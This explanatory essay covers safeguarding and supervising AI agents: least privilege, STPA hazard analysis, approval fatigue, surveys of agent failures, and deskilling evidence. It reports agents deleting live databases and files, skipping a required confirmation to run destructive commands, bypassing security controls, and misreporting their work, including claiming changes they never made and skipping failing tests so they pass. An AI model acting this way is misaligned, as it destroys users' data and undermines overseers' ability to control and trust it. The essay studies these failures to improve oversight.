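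Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone only created duplicates. The loss also required a shared setup, an agent with permission to destroy it, and a database without deletion protection. Grigorev knew the tool, and blames himself for delegating its most dangerous commands to the agent and never fully testing whether he could restore his backups.

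### The judgement behind ordinary limits

Least privilege means giving every person and program only the access that its job requires. This is hard to judge because people complain at once when access is too limited, but excess access may cause no trouble for years. *Design Principles*, a textbook chapter on computer security, notes that most systems lack permissions fine enough to apply the principle exactly. On a traditional UNIX computer, for example, an account that can back up every file can also delete every file. When the right permission does not exist, the administrator has to either give an AI agent too much access or leave the job to a person.

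A separate test environment protects live data only if the agent cannot reach the live system from it. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an agent that received a request involving a single database field and deleted 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to the live database. A more capable model does not remove the problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Labelling an environment "test" does not prevent this, so the administrator has to give it credentials that the live system will refuse, and check that it does.

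Limits on spending and on the rate of actions cap the damage from repeated errors. If an agent normally merges up to 40 pairs of duplicate patient records a day, a daily limit of 50 means an error that staff notice after two days affects at most 100 pairs. A limit of 5,000 would give almost no protection, and a limit of 20 would stop the agent on ordinary days. Choosing a good limit requires knowing the usual volume of work and how quickly staff would notice an error. Such limits would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage.

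If actions are reversible, nobody needs to predict which ones will be mistakes. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. But if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, it will be permanently gone before the staff return on Monday. The delay also does not cover data that someone deletes inside a database while the volume remains. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had their own backups.

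Ordinary users need this kind of protection too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that the agent deleted William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. Baude recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox, which required a copy the agent had not destroyed but no knowledge of AI.

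A person can confirm actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a letter, before the system takes them. Crane argues that the agent must not be able to supply the confirmation itself. Prisma's experience supports this. When its software refused to run a destructive command without confirmation, the error message included the option for skipping that step, and agents used it. A code sent to a doctor's phone would be safer, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages. Somebody also has to decide which actions are serious enough to need confirmation, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

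Finally, a stop function, which EU law requires for high-risk systems, has to leave things in a safe state. Grigorev stopped Terraform in time to prevent most of the duplication, but the half-finished result led to the disastrous clean-up. For the agent that merges patient records, a database specialist could make each merge a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes entirely. A supervisor could then stop the agent at any moment without leaving a patient's history split between two records.

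### Hazard analysis

Crane and Grigorev discovered their gaps when they lost data. Safety engineers have methods for finding such gaps beforehand, and one of the most influential is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the engines on landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a false signal, as engineers expected them to. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The PocketOS deletion was similar in that the token gave the access it was set up to give and Railway's software carried out the request.

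Analysts using this method first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning system conditions that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. Next they draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. They then identify how each command could be unsafe. Last, they work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as the controller having wrong information about the system, as Terraform did when it had the wrong state file.

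A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the agent that merges duplicate patient records, an analysis of the command "merge" might begin like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | A patient keeps two records, and the doctor opens the one without the allergy | A clerk receives a weekly list of likely duplicates |
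| The agent gives it when it should not | Two patients with the same name and birthday end up with one record | The database refuses a merge unless the patient numbers match |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes the duplicate before copying its contents | The agent cannot delete; the database archives duplicates after copying |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The connection fails halfway through | The database undoes incomplete merges |

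A person needs to check for the missing merge, because no restriction can make an agent do something it has overlooked. The other safeguards are permissions or properties of the database and do not depend on the model's cooperation.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. That rule would have been useful to Crane and Grigorev, who both relied on backups that a single command could delete. Their method, STPA, also suits the software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI tools that help with safety analysis, and finds hazards such as emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors.

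Beginners can learn the basics of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) quickly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) gave 21 students two hours of training in each of three methods and had them analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements the students reported. Listing the ways each component can fail produced 33%, and working backwards from an accident to its causes produced 23%. STPA took longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88 for the other two, although Leveson and Thomas claim that it saves time. The experiment did not test whether the requirements would make a system safer.

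Proficiency in STPA takes longer, about 40 hours of hands-on instruction according to Thomas (2024) in *STPA Introduction*. A hospital could therefore train an administrator in about a working week, but someone who knows the patient records would still have to take part in the analysis.

### The cost in usefulness

How much extra work a limit creates for people depends on how often the agent needs the access it removes. Suppose that 5 of an agent's 500 weekly tasks require the dangerous credential, and that a person can do each of them in ten minutes. Removing the credential then adds 50 minutes of work a week, or about 17 hours over the 20 weeks in which the hospital could expect one destructive action. Losing a live database would almost certainly be worse. But if 400 of the tasks required the credential, a person would need about 67 hours a week to do them, and the hospital would do better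 to let the agent keep its access and improve its own ability to undo mistakes.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, look for limits that remove less of what an agent can do. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason. The user's confirmation did not prevent the disclosure because it covered the new time but not the wording of the email.

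Doshi and colleagues use an adapted form of STPA to turn possible losses into rules, which software separate from the agent checks before each action. The software blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and refers doubtful ones to the user. For an agent that manages a calendar, the strictest rule would block all email once the agent has read the calendar. This would prevent it from leaking appointments, but the agent has to read the calendar to find conflicts, so it could never email anyone about a change. A looser rule hides unrelated appointments from the agent while it writes the email.

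A computer search of a simplified model found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient in the model, but Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce them. The rules work only if someone correctly labels the data as private or public. Doshi and colleagues restrict the method to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything.

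### Harmful advice

The calendar rules can keep a diagnosis out of an email because they control which information reaches it, but they cannot check whether that information is correct. Restrictions therefore do little about the wrong dose in a doctor's letter.

Some limits on content are possible. A pharmacist could set a maximum dose for each drug, and the hospital's software could reject any letter that gives a higher one. This would catch a dose ten times too high. It would miss a dose of 5 mg for a patient who needs 3 mg, if 5 mg is normal for other patients. The software could also compare the draft with the prescription, but there is no prescription yet when the program is advising the doctor on what to prescribe. The administrator can stop the program from acting on its own advice, but the doctor still has to judge whether the advice is right.

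## Supervising AI agents while they work

An AI agent with well-chosen permissions can still do its job badly. The agent that merges duplicate patient records may be unable to delete anything, but it could replace the current address with an old one in every record it merges. To prevent this, somebody has to supervise the agent while it works.

A hospital clerk with this job first delegates the work by telling the agent what to merge and what to leave alone. The clerk may then approve each step or let the agent continue without asking. While the agent runs, the clerk can watch the log and interrupt. The clerk then reviews the result.

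Supervising an agent while it works is harder than checking a letter, which is one finished page that the doctor can compare with the prescription. An agent's steps build on one another, so a step can look right and still rest on an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent merging records decides at the start that the newer of two records always has the correct address. It then applies that rule to every later merge, and a clerk who missed the decision has little reason to object to any of them.

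Supervisors also leave most decisions about how to do the work to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100.

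### More actions than anyone can review

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a clerk needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all takes 400 × 15 = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. A clerk who did nothing else would review 240 actions an hour, and the backlog would grow by 160.

Many people now run several agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of their own company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week.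 Much of that text is probably not worth reading, so the estimates measure the volume of output better than the amount of supervision it needs.

With six agents, the clerk could review 240 of 2,400 actions an hour. If the clerk chose them at random, each harmful action would have a 10% chance of being reviewed. Reviewing the irreversible actions first would make more sense. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface. At that rate, six agents would take about 19 irreversible actions an hour, and the clerk could spend three minutes on each.

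Claude made that estimate by reading each action in context, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so a hospital's share could be quite different. The clerk would also miss the bad address rule, because each merge can be undone. The clerk therefore has to spend some time on the decisions that many later actions depend on.

### What changes with experience

The same study shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's prompt and the point where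 the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may instead have grown complacent. They may have turned off approval requests because they were tired of them, and may interrupt more for reasons largely unrelated to catching errors.

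The reasons for interrupting fit either account. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted when they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

The switch to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole increase in interruptions. Let *x* be the interruption rate in automatically approved sessions and *y* the rate in all others. If neither rate changes with experience, and both kinds of session have equally many turns, then

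0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 5% and 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 9%,

which gives *x* = 21% and *y* = 1%. Unless the real gap is that wide, experienced users must also interrupt more often within at least one kind of session.

But they may still intervene less overall, because someone who is asked to approve each step can also refuse. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. If a new user receives four requests in a turn and has a 7% chance of refusing each one, they will refuse at least one in 25% of turns. Automatic approval removes those refusals, and four extra interruptions per 100 turns would not make up for them, though many of the refusals may have been pointless.

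To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to know when the agent was actually going wrong. The following invented figures are for 100 turns, ten of which contain a serious mistake:

| | Interruptions | In the 10 faulty turns | In the 90 sound turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Experienced user with well-aimed attention | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Complacent experienced user | 9 | 2 | 7 |

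Both experienced users have the 9% rate that Anthropic measured. An experiment could tell them apart by inserting known errors into tasks and recording how many errors new and experienced users caught and how quickly. Both groups would need the same tasks and settings because, as Anthropic points out, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each step. Following the same people over time would also help, since those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start.

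The study of 400,000 sessions offers some support for well-aimed attention, though it measured people's expertise in the task, not their experience with the tool. Experts reached verified success in 15% of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. Passing tests also counted as evidence of success, so a session could be rated a success even if the user was wrong to trust the tests. At most, the results show that people who know the subject are probably better at helping an agent recover from visible problems.

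Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The figure of 100 minutes of review per hour of work is better evidence for it than the interruption rates are.

### How supervising an agent wears down attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents damage the abilities people need to supervise them. The person using an agent is usually also its supervisor, and has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and within the task.

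They describe three kinds of damage within a working session. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, since a careful person would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

People also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening in a system and what it implies. A clerk who has made the first 20 merges by hand knows which records are messy and what the agent has to work around. After two hours of watching, the same clerk may receive a request to "resolve the remaining conflicts" and not know which conflicts remain, which makes the request hard to judge, though it is still easy to approve.

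Finally, supervisors take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and often work. They fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests leave out something important, and the supervisor then has no other check.

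These problems can reinforce one another if developers train agents on people's approvals. Tired supervisors are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them, which makes careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but do not measure it. The experiments on training models for human approval make it plausible.

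To address these problems, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the supervisor judges them in context. They also suggest that software check whatever needs no judgement, and that people take breaks, rotate between tasks or write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down, even if they rely on those systems more sensibly.

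### Objections to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Anthropic's figures show that users supervise agents differently after a few hundred sessions, but not whether they supervise them better.

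Other critics say that the remedy is better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but object that people rarely read the details, that explanations can mislead, and that no interface can relieve fatigue at the end of a long shift. The critics' case is stronger than they allow. Software that reduces 2,400 actions to the 19 irreversible ones helps the clerk more than rest would, provided that it sorts them correctly. A fuller log, however, would make the clerk's job harder by adding more to read.

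The most ambitious objection is that supervision will become unnecessary once developers align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that safety rules require supervision now. They add that people want different things, so a flexible agent will sometimes fail somebody. Even an agent that tried to do what the clerk wanted would have to guess at anything the clerk left unsaid.

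### What users say goes wrong

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied these mismatches between what people expect and how an agent carries out the task. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about programming or running language models, and used a language model to find the relevant complaints. They left out cases where the agent simply could not do the work. The result was 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

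| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | Runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | Departs from the plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports a change it never made | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Takes a consequential step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | Sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
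| Exposure of information | Gives a stranger customers' names | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Told to make failing tests pass, sets them to be skipped | 1.9% |

These shares show what people complain about on Reddit, which is a poor guide to what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. The categories they had encountered most often were not those with the most Reddit posts (rank correlation 0.03).

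People's unprompted recall was no more reliable. When first asked for an example, only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it had experienced it. A hospital that asks its staff what has gone wrong with an agent should therefore give them a list of possible failures.

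The participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). For example, they rated bypassing a security control among the most severe failures and expected it to be hard to spot. The study did not test whether anyone actually noticed such failures.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that people give less weight to risks they know from experience than to risks they have read about. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that people can report only the failures they notice. Someone whose agent had bypassed a control without their knowledge would be counted as never having experienced that failure. Similarly, someone who has caught several such failures may come to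 think they are easy to catch, because they don't know about the ones they missed.

### What stating expectations can achieve

An instruction like "fix this code" leaves the agent to decide how far to go, how much time and money to use, and when to ask. Users might have prevented some reported failures by settling these points first. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of the failures, excessive use of time or money 9.1%, and consequential steps taken without asking 4.2%.

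But ignored instructions made up another 13.0%, and departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved, made up 11.5%. In many of these cases the user had already said what they wanted. An instruction lets the supervisor check the agent's actions against it, though it does not guarantee compliance, as the replays of the AISI incident showed. Without one, the supervisor has to decide afterwards whether an unexpected change was a mistake or a reasonable choice.

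Agents show some sign of getting better at following instructions. Adherence failures fell from 31% of reported failures to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while termination and resource failures became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may have responded to better compliance by delegating larger tasks, which give an agent more opportunity to waste time and money.

The long-term remedy that survey participants proposed most often was changing their instructions, which made up 36% of the proposed measures. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while people who had experienced it more often chose new instructions or manual checks. People may choose a new instruction only because writing one is quicker than setting up a permission, so experience is not necessarily the better guide.

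Mittal and colleagues also recommend that agents show a preview of the whole job before starting, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy. They suggest that finished work come with evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

### Managing several agents

People who run many agents begin to spend their time organising the agents' supervision. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that make agents' work visible. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions. According to Hochstein, the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. Employees have written specifications for groups of agents, reviewed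 agents' performance and set one agent to check another's output.

One agent also sorts the requests that the others send to people. An engineer quoted in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Hochstein connects this to an older finding from automation research that a machine cannot judge when to interrupt people without some idea of what they are doing.

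An agent that sorts requests saves the supervisor's attention, but its mistakes are hard to see. If it mistakes an urgent request, such as one about a cut finger, for a minor one, such as one about a juice box, the supervisor may never read it. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the requests the agent ranked low. Anthropic is far from a typical employer. A hospital with two agents will not need 22% of anyone's sessions for this, but it may need the same skills on a smaller scale.

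### Writing a brief and choosing checkpoints

A brief is checkable if the supervisor can tell afterwards, without relying on the agent's report, whether the agent followed it. "Tidy up the duplicate records" is not checkable. The supervisor could instead tell the agent to merge only records with the same patient number, keep every allergy listed in either, list conflicting addresses for a clerk to resolve, change nothing else, and stop after 50 pairs. The clerk can then count the records, search for missing allergies and look for changes elsewhere in the database.

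Writing this takes more knowledge of patient records than of AI. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, and can spot the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. Its researchers would class this accountant as an expert at the task.

Checkpoints are most useful soon after the agent makes a choice that much of the later work depends on, and just before it does something irreversible. If the agent merges 40 pairs of records a day using the wrong address rule, a clerk who reviews the first ten merges has ten records to repair, while one who waits until the end of the week has 200. After the first check, the clerk can look less often until the agent reaches a different kind of record or somebody changes its instructions.

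Checks at fixed intervals are easier to arrange but may come at the wrong times. The supervisor needs to know the work well enough to tell which early decisions will be hard to reverse.

### Recognising drift and losing track

An agent drifts when its work gradually moves away from the brief. Early signs include changes to records or files that the task did not mention, repeated attempts at a step that has already failed, extra components that nobody requested, and a report that no longer matches the log. Some cases are obvious, such as one described by a user of the programming tool Cursor, in which an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In another post, an agent claimed to have finished work on 15 files, and the user discovered only later that it had not properly updated one of them.

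An unexpected step may also be a sensible response to something the agent found. The supervisor can ask the agent for its reason, but checking what has changed is safer. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues now reads the list of changes before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another limits the agent's time and number of attempts, and stops it if it keeps repeating itself without progress. These limits are useful because they do not depend on the supervisor paying attention at the time.

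Supervisors also have to notice when they have stopped following the agent's work, which is difficult because approving requests feels much the same whether or not they are following it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at important moments. A supervisor who cannot answer, or cannot say what the agent will change next without rereading its summary, should pause the agent and look at the records.

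An organisation can look for similar signs from outside. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether they take no longer to review complicated actions than simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these proves inattention, since supervisors also get faster with practice. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

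Keeping the agent busy hardly matters to the hospital, because the duplicate records can wait while the clerk pauses the agent and works out what it is doing. Pausing can still feel wasteful. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's Claude sessions, and the company describes human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein observes, however, that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

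## Gaining, measuring and keeping the skill

A clerk who pauses an agent can work out what it has done to the patient records because the clerk used to merge records by hand. Once the agent does the merging, the clerk stops practising, and the clerk's successor may never learn how. People had the same worry about automation in factories and cockpits decades before anyone supervised a language model.

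### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make its operator's job harder:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets what is left, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become an inexperienced one.
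3. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than the ordinary work ever required.
4. Watching is a poor substitute for practice, and people do it badly. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.
5. The better the system works, the less practice the operator gets. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

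Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual control. The operators may have wanted the practice, or just been bored.

Some of this applies less to AI. A chemical plant operator may have seconds to act, but a hospital can switch off its letter-writing program and send the letters the next day. Some supervising skills also get daily practice. The consultant still prescribes blood thinners on the ward, and so can stay able to recognise a wrong dose without writing letters. A clerk who writes briefs for agents every day will probably get better at it.

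It is less clear that people who work with AI get more practice at reviewing. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported reviewing less of other developers' code when they worked with AI. They may have been reading the AI's code instead. One Anthropic engineer who did so estimated that reviewing and revising had become at least 70% of the job. But reviewing the AI's code may teach programmers little if they seldom learn which errors they missed. Bainbridge makes a similar point about operators, who develop knowledge of a process only if they use that knowledge and see the results.

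### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill after a machine takes over the work, comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

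*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

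But other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

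Another result suggests that something besides skill may have changed. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than they had found unaided before the AI was introduced. The patients or the working conditions may have been different, or the AI may not have made up for the skill the doctors had lost. The difference may also be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

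A Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, followed doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, counted the examinations in which 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
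|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment their results without it were about the same as at the start. Apparently they hadn't lost skill or learned anything lasting. The experienced doctors showed no significant change, though the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

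A third study found a gain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked at the first 1,000 unaided examinations by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the three who had trained without it in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have taken about a minute longer over each examination, perhaps because frequent prompts had taught them to look carefully. But six doctors are too few to rule out chance, even with 6,000 patients. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had higher detection rates than all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

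Together, these three studies do not establish that AI makes doctors worse within months. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses. None of the studies followed doctors who had relied on AI for ten years.

### Learning with AI help

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

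According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is slightly smaller, at about 15 percentage points. The AI users did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a supervisor most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

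How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
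| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. Still, the groups in the first and fourth rows both had the assistant write their code. The main difference was that one group spent a few minutes asking questions afterwards, which would be easy to teach.

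The experiment lasted about an hour and concerned something new, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers forget old skills. Anthropic (2025) studied this among its own staff, surveying 132 engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes the coding skills that relying on Claude may erode. Some engineers occasionally do a task by hand to maintain their skills. Others were not worried. One said they had lost skills but expected to regain them if necessary, and another did not expect programming to return to the old way.

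That second reply addresses the worry about writing code better than the worry about checking it. Even if nobody writes code by hand again, somebody may still have to notice that a program is wrong. The staff reported their impressions, under their own names, to an employer that sells the product, and nobody tested their skills.

### Practice on failures

Long experience in a job does not guarantee skill in supervising AI that does the job. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional software developers, concludes that people can learn to work well with AI, but that the skill does not reliably come with seniority.

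One way to train supervisors is to give them practice with failures they see too rarely in ordinary work. The performance test with 20 draft letters could serve as a drill if the doctor learned after each decision whether it was right. On the ward, a doctor who signs a wrong dose may never find out. Unlike the warning display in Qazi's trial, this drill should make doctors better at catching errors without a warning.

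Bainbridge's advice on simulators applies well to supervising AI. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, and still pictures are enough for faults that show in a still picture, such as a wrong dose in a letter. If operators have to notice a change over time, the simulator has to run over time too. To train a clerk to notice an agent drifting from its brief, a hospital would replay the log of a real session, action by action, and see when the clerk stops it. The drill should also include restoring the old records, since a clerk who has never done this may discover during a real failure that the backup does not work.

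Supervisors can also work without AI at intervals. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They see no harm in doctors practising one part of the work less if they direct that attention elsewhere and keep the skills they need when the AI fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares such practice to pilots flying without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require it instead of relying on individuals' good intentions.

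None of these proposals comes with evidence of how much practice is enough, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular unaided practice is sufficient. The centres used the AI on some dates and not on others, so after it was introduced the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If their skill did decline, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Perhaps they needed feedback on what they had missed, which turning off the AI does not provide.

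Working without AI takes extra time, but the amount is at least predictable. If writing a letter takes ten minutes and checking an AI draft takes two, a doctor who writes two of the day's 20 letters unaided spends 16 extra minutes.

Rotation is another option. A clerk who supervises the agent for four days and merges records by hand on the fifth keeps meeting the messy cases the agent handles. The change of task may also relieve approval fatigue, but each handover takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A clerk taking over a running agent needs a similar period to get a feel for its work.

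### Airport baggage screening

Airport security officers examine X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag for the officer to find. Regulators in many countries require such a system, which is also used to identify officers who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

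In the experiments on rare targets, people missed a larger share of weapons in suitcases when weapons were rarer. The inserted images make weapons more common, so there is good reason to expect them to help.

The main risk is that officers learn to recognise artefacts, visible signs that an inserted image is artificial, and so score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of the images, and the screeners saw artefacts in 24% of them. Other images showed unrealistic scenes.

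This evaluation tested the images but not whether the system leads officers to stop more real weapons. That is much harder to find out because an airport doesn't know how many weapons its officers miss. The airport could send testers through with dummy weapons in real bags and compare officers who had practised on inserted images with officers who had not.

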